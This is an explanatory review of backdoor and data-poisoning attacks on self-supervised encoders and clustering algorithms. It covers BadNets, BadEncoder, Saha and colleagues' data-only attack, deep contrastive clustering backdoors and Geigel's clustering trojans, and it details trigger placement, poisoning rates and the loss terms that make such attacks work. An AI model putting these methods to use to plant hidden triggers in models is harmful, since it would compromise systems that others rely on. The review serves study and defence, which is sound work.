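# Backdoor attacks on unsupervised and self-supervised learning by attackers who do not control training

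## What is a backdoor attack, and what does this attacker control?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model acquires in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so the usual tests don't reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a patch in an image or a phrase in a text, and anyone who knows it can activate the behaviour. Most research on backdoors deals with models that learn from labelled examples. A smaller literature covers whether an attacker with access only to the data can do the same to a model that learns from unlabelled data.

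Backdoor attacks are easier to follow when the training data is labelled. An image classifier trains on pictures paired with the names of their classes, and it comes to rely on whatever features predict the name. An attacker can add pictures that carry a trigger and a false label. In those pictures the trigger predicts the false label better than anything else, so the classifier learns to rely on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with American traffic signs in *BadNets*. For each of three triggers, they added the trigger to pictures of stop signs, labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on them together with clean pictures. The detectors classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a detector trained only on clean data. Gu and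 colleagues also found groups of neurons in the networks that fired only when the trigger was present.

In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker does the training. The victim sends a dataset and a network design to an outside firm, which can change anything before returning the finished model. In some experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to get training to converge. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few pictures. About 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 were enough to make a face-recognition system assign over 90% of triggered inputs to a person of the attacker's choice. This attacker still chose the label of each added picture, which an attacker cannot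 do when the data is unlabelled.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Adding those 50 pictures is a case of data poisoning, which means changing or adding training data to make the model misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, which shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. In an early example, researchers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block good messages. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few inputs chosen in advance, such as a particular photograph, which the attacker need not alter at test time. A backdoor also leaves general accuracy intact, but it works on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction.

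The word "targeted" causes some confusion. In the title of the face-recognition paper, it means that the backdoor leads to a target class chosen by the attacker, and NIST classifies that attack as a backdoor attack. Backdoors can also be untargeted. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has no labels and so cannot aim at a class; the trigger just makes the model fail. This differs from availability poisoning because the model stays accurate on inputs without the trigger.

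A backdoor attacker has to poison the training data and then present the trigger to the model at test time. Poisoning the data gains the attacker very little if they can never give the trained model an input.

### Learning without labels

Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. Clustering, for example, sorts items into groups by similarity. Self-supervised learning is the branch of unsupervised learning in which the training target comes from the data itself. One method hides a word in a sentence and trains a model to restore it. Another cuts a picture into tiles, shuffles them and trains a model to recover the order.

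Unsupervised and self-supervised learning usually produce an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its embedding. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar embeddings, so someone with only a few labelled examples can use it to build a classifier. Getting from raw data to a working classifier takes four stages, and different parties often carry them out.

The first is collection, in which a company or laboratory gathers unlabelled data, often by scraping the web. It chooses the sources, but strangers made the content. The image model SEER learned from a billion random Instagram pictures, and Saha, Tejankar and colleagues are sure that nobody inspected them (*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). Checking a collection of that size for tampering would take about as much work as labelling it, and self-supervised learning is meant to avoid that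 work.

The next stage is pre-training, the long, general stage in which the encoder learns from the whole collection. Whoever runs it controls the code, settings and hardware, and needs a lot of hardware. For example, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained one standard-sized encoder for about eight hours on 512 cores of Google's specialised chips.

A third party, who may never have seen the pre-training data, may then use the encoder to train a downstream classifier on its own labelled data. In the standard pipeline described in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), this party can either adjust the encoder as well or keep it fixed and train only a small prediction head. Finally, an operator deploys the classifier and runs it on inputs from the outside world. The operator rarely controls these inputs, which gives the attacker a second opportunity to act.

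A backdoor can survive when one party passes a network to another, who retrains it for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish ones. The new classifier got 74.9% of ordinary signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A classifier built the same way from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form.

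### Contrastive learning, step by step

Many attacks on image encoders target contrastive learning, which gives matching items similar embeddings and, in many versions, pushes other items apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a contrastive method that does both.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each, called views. It does this with random changes, called augmentations, which crop the image, distort its colours and blur it. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a shorter list of numbers for comparison. Two views of the same image match, and all other pairs in the batch are non-matching. The training step adjusts both networks to make matching views more alike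 and non-matching views less alike. A batch of *N* images yields 2*N* views, so each view has one match and 2(*N* − 1) non-matches, which is 16,382 non-matches for a batch of 8,192 images. After training, the trainer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

A loss function puts a number on how badly the encoder is doing, and training lowers that number. The usual one here is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. For a single view it reads

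$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $u$ is the embedding of the view in question (in SimCLR, after the projection head);
- $v_0$ is the embedding of its match, the other view of the same image;
- $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the embeddings of $K$ non-matching views;
- $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v_i$, for each $i$ from 0 to $K$; it is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed;
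- $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that the trainer sets;
- $e$ is the constant 2.718..., and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Training averages $\ell$ over many views. We can read the fraction, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the encoder picks the true match out of the $K+1$ candidates. So InfoNCE is an ordinary classification loss in which the correct answer is the other view of the same image.

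In a small example with one match and two non-matches, let each embedding have two numbers, let $u = (1, 0)$, and set the temperature to 0.5.

| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine similarity with $u$ | $e^{s_i/0.5}$ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$, the match | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| $v_1$, non-matching | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| $v_2$, non-matching | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

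The exponentials add up to 6.25, so the match has a share of 0.79 and the loss is −log 0.79, or about 0.23. If the encoder had swapped the first two embeddings, putting the wrong image close to $u$ and the match at a right angle, the match's share would be only 0.16 and the loss 1.83. An encoder that scored all three candidates equally would give each a share of one third, for a loss of 1.10.

The shares also determine how strongly each training step moves $u$. The step pulls $u$ towards its match in proportion to one minus the match's share, here 0.21, and pushes it away from each non-match in proportion to that non-match's share. The push away from $v_1$, the nearer non-match, is therefore about three times as strong as the push away from $v_2$. A lower temperature makes the differences between the shares larger. At a temperature of 0.1, the embeddings in the table give a loss of almost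 zero, while the swapped version gives about 8.

The formula contains no classes. Besides the pixels, the training step uses only the fact that two views came from the same picture, so what the encoder learns depends heavily on what the augmentations leave intact. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that no single augmentation was enough to produce good embeddings, even though the encoder could identify the matching pairs almost perfectly. They suspected that with crops alone, the encoder could match views by colour, since two patches of one picture usually have similar colours. An encoder can achieve a low loss by using an easy cue that survives in both views, without learning much about the objects in the picture. Because there are no labels to falsify, an attacker has to exploit cues of this sort.

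### BYOL and SimSiam

Non-matching pairs are necessary in InfoNCE because they prevent collapse, where an encoder gives every image the same embedding. If training only rewarded agreement between matching views, a collapsed encoder would score perfectly. Under InfoNCE it scores poorly, because the matching view has the same embedding as every other candidate.

BYOL, the method in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, uses no non-matching pairs and relies instead on an asymmetry between two networks, the online network and the target network. Each receives a different view of the same image. The online network has an extra part, the predictor, and learns to predict the target network's output. The loss is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the prediction and that output, so it is 0 when they point the same way. Training treats the target network's output as fixed (a stop-gradient), so the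 loss changes only the online network's weights. At each step, the target network's weights move slightly toward the online network's. Early in training, the new target weights are 99.6% the old target weights and 0.4% the online network's.

Collapse would still minimise this loss, and it is not obvious why training does not cause it. Grill and colleagues hypothesise that the predictor and the slow-moving target together make the collapsed solutions unstable. They saw no collapse in their experiments, whereas a similar scheme without the predictor did collapse. A simple classifier on top of a BYOL encoder reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

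SimSiam is simpler still, keeping the predictor and the stop-gradient but not the slow-moving second network. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, describe its loss as symmetrical because each view takes a turn as the one to predict. Like much of the literature, they class BYOL and SimSiam as contrastive learning, although neither is literally contrastive. Both pull two views of the same image together, as SimCLR does, but only SimCLR also explicitly pushes views of different images apart.

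### The data-only attacker

A data-only attacker can place data in the training set but cannot touch the code, the settings, the hardware or the finished model. Saha and colleagues study an attacker of this kind, who releases poisoned images on the web, hopes that a scraper collects some of them, and needs no information about the network's design or the training settings. Scraping is one of several ways poisoned data can enter a dataset. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has changed or added, is usually small; it is 0.5% in Saha and colleagues' main experiments.

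*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers a much stronger attacker, who either pre-trains an encoder as a service or downloads someone else's clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Victims then train classifiers on the attacker's encoder with their own clean labels, and the attacker does not interfere with those labels or that training.

| Stage | Who normally runs it | Data-only attacker | BadEncoder attacker |
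|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The dataset's builder | Places some poisoned items | Need not interfere |
| Pre-training | The encoder's developer | No access | Alters the encoder after pre-training and distributes it |
| Training the downstream classifier | The encoder's user | No access | No access |
| Deployment | The classifier's operator | Presents inputs with the trigger | Presents inputs with the trigger |

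Access to the encoder gives the BadEncoder attacker a large advantage, because the attacker can write the loss function. Jia and colleagues continue training a clean encoder with a loss that has three aims. Images with the trigger should get embeddings close to that of a reference image, which is a picture of the target class that the attacker holds. The reference image and ordinary images should both keep roughly their original embeddings. Across six combinations of pre-training and downstream data, between 95% and 99.7% of triggered images were classified as the target class, and accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's.

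Their experiments also tested the attack with each aim removed in turn. Without the first, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.5%, about chance level for the ten classes in that test. Without the second, it fell to 59%. Without the third, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack also failed because the downstream classifier no longer recognised the reference image. An attacker who controls only data cannot impose any of these aims directly. They can only supply examples and rely on the victim's own loss function to produce the association.

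Even the stronger attacker depends on a classifier that somebody else builds, because the attack works only if that classifier recognises the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 99.7% with one photograph of a truck as the reference image, but only 11.6% and 0.2% with two other truck photographs.

Dai and colleagues divide the literature the same way, into "data-poisoning-only" and "encoder-controlled" attacks. The distinction matters for interpreting success rates, because a rate near 100% from an attacker who tunes the encoder is almost no evidence of what poisoned data can do by itself.

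### Measuring an attack

An encoder outputs only embeddings, so a backdoor in it has no class attached. Researchers therefore train a downstream classifier on the encoder and measure the backdoor's effect on its predictions. They commonly use linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its embeddings.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A stealthy attack leaves it where it would have been, so the figure needs a comparison with a model that learned from clean data. (Jia and colleagues keep the name "clean accuracy" for the clean model and call the other figure "backdoored accuracy", though both come from inputs without the trigger.)

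The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. In practice, it is never zero, even without an attack. A classifier that ignores the trigger and spreads its answers evenly will put about 10% of inputs in the target class when there are 10 classes, and about 1% when there are 100. An attack success rate of 10% therefore means the attack failed on CIFAR-10, a common test set with 10 classes, but it is ten times the chance rate on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

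These chance levels assume classes of equal size. Jia and colleagues added the trigger to test images and ran them through classifiers built on encoders with no backdoor. On STL10, a balanced set with 10 classes, 10.4% were classified as the target class, close to the 10% expected by chance. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that also has 10 classes, the figure was 37.5% because the target digit was the most common one. Someone who saw only the 37.5% might mistake it for a partly successful attack.

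Saha and colleagues instead report false positives, the number of triggered images from other classes that the classifier puts in the target class. Their ImageNet-100 test set has 5,000 images, 50 per class, so 4,950 are outside the target class. Random guessing would put about 50 of those in the target class. With "goose" as the target and BYOL as the training method, false positives rose from 10 with a clean encoder to 2,635 with a poisoned one. That is 53% of the 4,950 images, a large effect but still well below what BadEncoder achieves.

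Jia and colleagues define the attack success rate to include images that truly belong to the target class, which a count of false positives leaves out. On a balanced test set with 10 classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would have an attack success rate of 10% and no false positives.

A trigger can also lower accuracy without a backdoor, because the patch hides part of the image. In the goose experiment, adding the trigger to the images lowered the clean model's accuracy from 60% to 53% and the poisoned model's from 62% to 30%. Only the part of the poisoned model's drop beyond the clean model's seven points is evidence of a backdoor.

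An untargeted backdoor has no target class, so Wang and colleagues report accuracy on triggered inputs, which the attacker wants to be low. They also compute a success rate for the class that receives the most triggered inputs. Because they choose this class after seeing the results, the rate has a higher baseline than 10% or 1% and isn't directly comparable to the success rate of an attacker who named the class beforehand.

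## How did research on trojans in clustering begin, and where does it stand?

The first trojans in learning algorithms were closer to ordinary malware than to the altered stop signs of Gu and colleagues. Geigel (2013) trained a neural network on a compromised dataset and ran it with modified code. Training stored malicious software in the network's weights alongside what the network had learned for its normal task. One specific input made the modified code treat the stored data as a program.

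Later researchers use "trojan" for a network that gives wrong answers. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* applies it to hidden functions that a trigger pattern activates, and credits a 2017 paper by Liu and others with showing that a few malicious training samples can plant them. This sense and the 2013 one both involve a hidden behaviour and an input that activates it. But the stop-sign network does its damage when an ordinary program runs it, whereas the payload in the 2013 work would do nothing without the modified code.

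Geigel also assumes a very powerful attacker, who develops the software, runs the training and testing, sets the algorithm's parameters and composes the payload freely. Very little of this applies to an attacker who can only place data in somebody else's training set.

### The 2014 dissertation

In *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, Geigel (2014) tried to extend trojans to algorithms that learn without labels. He assumes in the full text that the attacker has access to the source code but no longer controls the training data, which now comes from the victim. In the abstract, he describes the new difficulty as an attacker who "does not control most of the environment", which someone who reads only the abstract could mistake for an attacker who can only manipulate data.

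To make the attack viable again, Geigel proposes new assumptions about the attacker, who knows what the application is for, has intercepted a sample of the data it will process, and can insert data into the stream. The attacker uses the sample to rehearse the attack and estimate what the rest of the data will look like. If they know nothing more, they assume that the data follows a bell-shaped distribution. Geigel considers two kinds of attacker, an insider with access to an organisation's programs and someone who distributes the clustering software.

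| | Geigel, 2013 | Geigel, 2014 | Data-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Modifies it | Modifies it | No access |
| Training data | Controls all of it | Sees a sample and inserts some items | Places some items |
| Training settings | Chooses them | Leaves them to the user in the experiments | No access |
| Result of activation | Hidden software runs | Hidden software runs | The model gives a wrong output |

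Without labels, the attacker has two problems. First, the inserted data must form a cluster separate from the victim's data, which Geigel approaches by estimating how densely each kind of data fills the space. Second, the program must recognise which cluster is malicious. A clustering algorithm does not label the groups it finds, so Geigel uses the added code to look for a property that the attacker chose in advance, but a data-only attacker has no such code.

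The experiments cover three algorithms, four encoding schemes and four public datasets, with eight payloads. The datasets describe metabolic networks, a water treatment plant, the space shuttle and household electricity use.

K-means, the simplest of the three algorithms, divides data into *k* clusters, where the user chooses *k* beforehand. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose the data is 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, with *k* = 2 and provisional centres at 1 and 12. The first three numbers go to the lower centre and the others to the upper one, the centres move to 2 and 11, and the algorithm stops. An outsider can poison this data without a label or a trigger by adding three items with the value 6. The same starting centres then move to 4 and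 11, so a later item with the value 7 joins the lower cluster instead of the upper one.

Adaptive resonance theory began as a theory of how the brain recognises objects and led to a family of neural networks. The version in the dissertation stores a prototype for each cluster. When an input arrives, the network finds the best-fitting prototype and compares the fit with a threshold, the vigilance parameter. If the fit meets the threshold, the input joins that cluster and the network adjusts the prototype. Otherwise the input starts a new cluster, so the user doesn't have to fix the number of clusters in advance. The remaining algorithm, the Kohonen network, arranges its units in a grid and moves the best-fitting unit and its neighbours towards each input, so that nearby units come to represent similar data.

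Geigel calls the results "moderate". He counted 33% of the k-means trials as free of error. Every trial on the Kohonen network had errors by his default measure, although the added code still recovered the payload each time. Adaptive resonance separated the payload from the victim's data much more reliably, but its success depended mainly on the vigilance parameter, which the user sets, and the inserted data could look odd enough to arouse suspicion. Geigel expects this trade-off in general, because data that differs greatly from the rest is easier for the algorithm to separate and for a person to notice.

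The abstract also reports two hypothesis tests that "yielded acceptance of the null hypothesis", which sounds like a finding that the attack failed. Neither test was about whether the attack worked. The first compared the four attacks with each other on the metabolic data, and its null hypothesis was that they did equally well. Geigel ranked them in each of six trials, giving 4 to the attack with the least error and 1 to the one with the most, and added up the ranks. The totals were 18.5 for k-means, 10 and 9 for the two attacks on the Kohonen network, and 22.5 for adaptive resonance. He reports a test statistic of 11.125, below the 12.838 that he required for significance at the strict 0.5% level. But his own formula and totals give a different result:

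$$\frac{12}{6 \cdot 4 \cdot 5}\left(18.5^2 + 10^2 + 9^2 + 22.5^2\right) - 3 \cdot 6 \cdot 5 = 12.95$$

Squaring 18 instead of 18.5 gives the figure of 11.125. The correct value is just above his threshold and well above 7.81, the threshold at the more usual 5% level. His data therefore suggest a real difference between the attacks, with adaptive resonance the most vulnerable of the three algorithms, though six trials is a small number.

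The second test examined whether padding the intercepted sample with simulated data during rehearsal helps the attacker. Geigel found no significant difference for k-means or for either attack on the Kohonen network, but with so few trials the test was very unlikely to detect one. Each attack on the Kohonen network left only five usable comparisons, and all five would have had to differ in the same direction for the result to be significant.

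### Poisoning without a trigger

Other researchers had already studied what an attacker can do to unsupervised learning by adding data alone. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) examined a system that detects unusual network traffic. It represents each piece of traffic as a point, computes the average of its training points, and flags any new point farther than a fixed radius from that average. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning, and every point it accepts as normal shifts the average a little. An attacker can send a series of points that the detector accepts, each moving the average closer to a malicious point, until the malicious point lies within the radius.

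The attacker in this study knows the algorithm and the training data but can only append new points. The number of points needed depends on whether the detector discards old ones. An accepted point lies at most *r* from the centre, so adding it to an average of *n* points moves the centre by at most *r*/*n*. If the detector keeps every point, *n* grows and the largest possible step shrinks, so moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, where *n* is the number at the start. Kloft and Laskov credit this exponential result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph, and show that the protection disappears when the detector discards an old point for each new one. In the simplest version, which removes a point equal to the current average each time, the step size stays the same and *nD* points are enough.

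For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two formulas give these minimum numbers of added points:

| Distance to move the centre | Unlimited memory | Fixed memory of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The first row matters most in practice. In the 2012 journal version, Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 types of real web attack lay outside the normal region, and the farthest was only about 0.18 radii away. Over such a short distance, even unlimited memory gives little protection. They then tried the attack on a detector that discards the stored point nearest to each new one, which is the hardest of their discarding rules to exploit. Overwriting between 2% and 35% of the training points was enough for the attack to succeed.

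Those figures are for an attacker who supplies all the new data. Normal traffic pulls the centre back, so an attacker with too small a share of the traffic can never move it far enough. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the necessary share is between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of the attack with the 15.2% threshold, an attacker with a 16% share succeeded and one with 14% failed. Producing even 5% of a busy website's traffic takes substantial resources.

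This is targeted poisoning, because the attacker uses no trigger and wants the detector to accept a malicious input chosen in advance. Moving the centre also causes false alarms, which a backdoor is supposed to avoid, because some normal traffic then falls outside the radius. In Kloft and Laskov's defence, the detector stops learning once the false alarm rate passes a set limit. A detector that consists of one average and one radius can't learn a separate response to a trigger, so the attacker can't change how it classifies one kind of input without affecting how it classifies others.

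Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) pointed out a more basic difficulty with clustering in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* They treat a clustering algorithm as a function that takes a whole dataset and returns a grouping of it. No finished model classifies new inputs in a later test phase, so the attacker can act only through the data to be clustered. There is also generally no "malicious" or "legitimate" class to define success. A backdoor attacker relies on both a test phase and defined classes when they present a trigger to a trained model and want a particular answer.

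Biggio and colleagues define attacks by their effect on the grouping. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds items to change the clustering of the original data as much as possible. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker alters their own items to blend into an existing cluster, while trying to leave the rest of the grouping alone. To measure the damage, they compare the groupings with and without the attack and check whether each pair of original items is together in one and apart in the other. This measure doesn't depend on how the clusters are named or numbered, which is arbitrary.

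Biggio and colleagues used single-linkage clustering as their case study. This method starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest. Since one close pair is enough for a merger, an attacker can join two large clusters by adding a few items in the gap between them. Dutrisac and Skillicorn had described this weakness, known as bridging, some years earlier. In experiments on malware samples and handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues found that a relatively small percentage of added items could seriously distort the result. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the data, the features and the algorithm, so the experiments measure the worst case. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) then showed that a very small percentage of added samples could significantly compromise Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware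 by behaviour.

Research continued slowly, and the attacks still did not use triggers. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) lists attacks on two more clustering algorithms and calls the research until then "very minimal". Most of those attacks required knowing which algorithm the victim used. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) removes that requirement with a search procedure that alters existing items over many generations. Its attack still aims to damage the grouping of the data being clustered.

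### Backdoors in deep clustering

Modern image clustering does have a test phase, because the algorithm trains a neural network that stays in use after training and can assign any new image to a cluster. An attacker can therefore try to plant a backdoor in it that a trigger activates. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) describe *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* as the first systematic study of this threat.

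Deep contrastive clustering trains an encoder and a set of cluster assignments together. One part of the loss is the familiar contrastive one for views of images. The other part applies the same idea to clusters. For every image in a batch, the network outputs a probability for each of *K* clusters. The probabilities for one cluster, listed across the whole batch, show which images belong to it. Training makes this list similar for the two sets of views and different from the lists for other clusters. An additional term keeps the network from putting everything in one cluster. It rewards a high value of

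$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{y}_k \log \bar{y}_k$$

where $\bar{y}_k$ is the average probability of cluster *k* over the batch. With ten clusters of equal size, *H* is about 2.30, and if all images go to one cluster it is 0.

In the threat model of Zhou and colleagues, the attacker replaces a small share of the unlabelled training images with copies that carry a trigger. The attacker has no labels and cannot change the network, the loss or the training settings. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network and training objective, while a black-box attacker knows neither and has to practise on a substitute model with similar data. Zhou and colleagues don't say which experiments belong to which setting, so the results don't show how much the extra knowledge helps.

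The experiments use three image collections: ImageNet-10 and STL-10, each with 13,000 images in 10 classes, and ImageNet-Dogs, with 19,500 images of 15 breeds. Most use a single clustering method, Contrastive Clustering. Zhou and colleagues measure the result with three standard scores that compare the clusters with true classes the network never saw. Clustering accuracy is the share of images whose cluster matches their class, after each cluster is paired with one class to give the best overall agreement. The adjusted Rand index measures how often the clusters and classes agree on whether two images belong together, corrected for chance. Normalised mutual information measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its class.

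The table gives clustering accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then on images with a trigger.

| Poisoning rate | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

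The first row is the control, a network trained on clean data. Triggers hardly affect it, so the losses in the other rows must come from what the poisoned networks learned. The effect varies widely between datasets. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy on triggered images falls by about two points on ImageNet-10 but collapses on STL-10. Accuracy on clean images mostly holds up, except on ImageNet-Dogs at a 10% poisoning rate, where it is more than 11 points below the clean model's. These poisoning rates are high. Even the lowest, 5%, is ten times the 0.5% used in the main experiments of Saha and colleagues, and it amounts to 650 of the 13,000 images in ImageNet-10.

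Three of the four triggered scores in the STL-10 column are below 10%. With ten clusters and ten classes, the best pairing of clusters with classes can't score that low, because it must do at least as well as the average of all possible pairings, which is 10%. Presumably Zhou and colleagues kept the pairing they had found on clean images. If so, a very low accuracy could mean that triggered images scatter at random, or that they move together into the wrong clusters. At a poisoning rate of 5%, normalised mutual information on triggered STL-10 images is still 35.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 70.7 on clean images, so a good deal of the grouping survives. At a rate of 20%, it falls to 14.4.

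The attack in the table also needs more information than the threat model allows. Zhou and colleagues gave each class its own trigger in training and then tested images with another class's trigger, which required knowing the classes. They explain that they used class identities only to define the groups for a controlled experiment, and that the victim's training used no labels. But an attacker without labels would have to find the groups some other way. When they poisoned images from only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy was 80.5% on triggered images from other classes and 89.3% on clean images, a loss of about 9 points. The loss was 15 points when they poisoned all the classes at a rate of 10%.

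At a 10% poisoning rate on ImageNet-10, the attack also reduced the accuracy of three other clustering methods from about 90% to 28.8%, 65.6% and 70.9%. The type of trigger mattered too. Four alternatives reduced accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, compared with 15 points for the default, which Zhou and colleagues adapted from an earlier backdoor attack. They think the two parts of the loss reinforce each other, with the first teaching the network to treat the trigger as a stable feature of an image and the second building a cluster around it. They acknowledge that their comparison of triggers doesn't separate the two effects, and this explanation remains a hypothesis.

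A partial repair trains the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on a small set of clean images. It raised accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%, but the defender must already have a clean network for the same task.

The "target" of such an attack is less clear than in a classifier, where the attacker can name the target class beforehand, for example speed-limit signs. A cluster has only a number, which can change between training runs, and it acquires a meaning when somebody looks at its contents. Zhou and colleagues say the attacker's goal could be to merge unrelated images into one cluster, move triggered images towards a target cluster, or break up the cluster structure. Their three scores measure how badly the trigger disrupts the grouping, but not where the images go. In classifier terms, the results demonstrate an untargeted backdoor. Evidence of a targeted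 one would be an attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered images that land in a cluster the attacker chose before the test, but the study doesn't report one.

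## Why is a backdoor harder to plant without labels?

When Gu and colleagues labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs, the false labels did most of the attack's work. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, write the loss for an attack of this kind as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\ell(h(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_*\in D_*}\,\ell(h(x_*), t)$$

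Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ holds clean images $x$ with their true labels $y$, $D_*$ holds images $x_*$ with the trigger, and $t$ is the target class. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second average. The loss $\ell$ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the stated label. For a triggered image, the loss is 4.6 if the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%. Lowering $L$ therefore directly trains the classifier to put triggered images in the target class.

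A data-only attacker can't write the loss function, but in supervised learning the victim minimises the attacker's objective just by training on the poisoned data. Suppose a share $p$ of the training images carry the trigger and the false label $t$. The victim's ordinary loss is then $(1-p)$ times the first average in the formula above plus $p$ times the second. Dividing by $1-p$ gives that formula, with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

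Without labels, the same poisoned dataset gives

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,\ell_c(x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_*\in D_*}\,\ell_c(x_*)$$

where $\ell_c$ is a loss such as InfoNCE or the BYOL loss, which compares two views of one image. The target class $t$ has dropped out. The second average now rewards only agreement between two views of the same poisoned picture, and an encoder that ignores the trigger can achieve that as easily as it does for a clean picture. Nothing in the formula rewards it for placing a triggered stop sign near the speed-limit signs.

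An attacker who controls training can put the target back. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, reduce the BadEncoder objective to the victim's usual loss plus the term

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(f(x_*), f(x_r)\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x_*$ is any image with the trigger and $x_r$ is a reference image. The term falls to 0 when the two embeddings point the same way.

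They also tested a variant that interferes with training by presenting a triggered image and a reference image as if they were two views of one picture. On ImageNet-100, its attack success rate was 96% to 99% with four learning methods, compared with 34% to 70% for the data-only attack of Saha and colleagues, which they ran in the same set-up. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the variant reached 69% to 80% and the data-only attack 40% to 69%. How much the missing term helps therefore depends a good deal on the dataset.

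### What stands in the attacker's way

Dai and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the missing labels. Without labels to falsify, an attacker has to find real pictures of the target class and add the trigger to those. This makes a trigger less useful even in supervised learning. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained supervised classifiers on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images, with every label correct. The attack success rate was 80.9% on CIFAR-10 but 24.8% on ImageNet-100, where the attack succeeded more often against all four self-supervised methods. A likely reason is that a correctly labelled picture of a goose already contains a goose, so the classifier can learn the label without relying much on the patch. If this is right, much of the supervised attacker's advantage comes from falsifying labels, and supervised learning with correct labels isn't always the easier target.

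The attacker also can influence only the embeddings, and someone else assigns classes to them later. Suppose poisoned data has moved the embeddings of triggered images close to those of trucks. A downstream classifier may still not predict "truck", because its predictions also depend on its own training data, which may not include a truck class. Li and colleagues tested their own attack, which targeted "truck", on downstream data without that class. The classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as buses, pickup trucks and trains.

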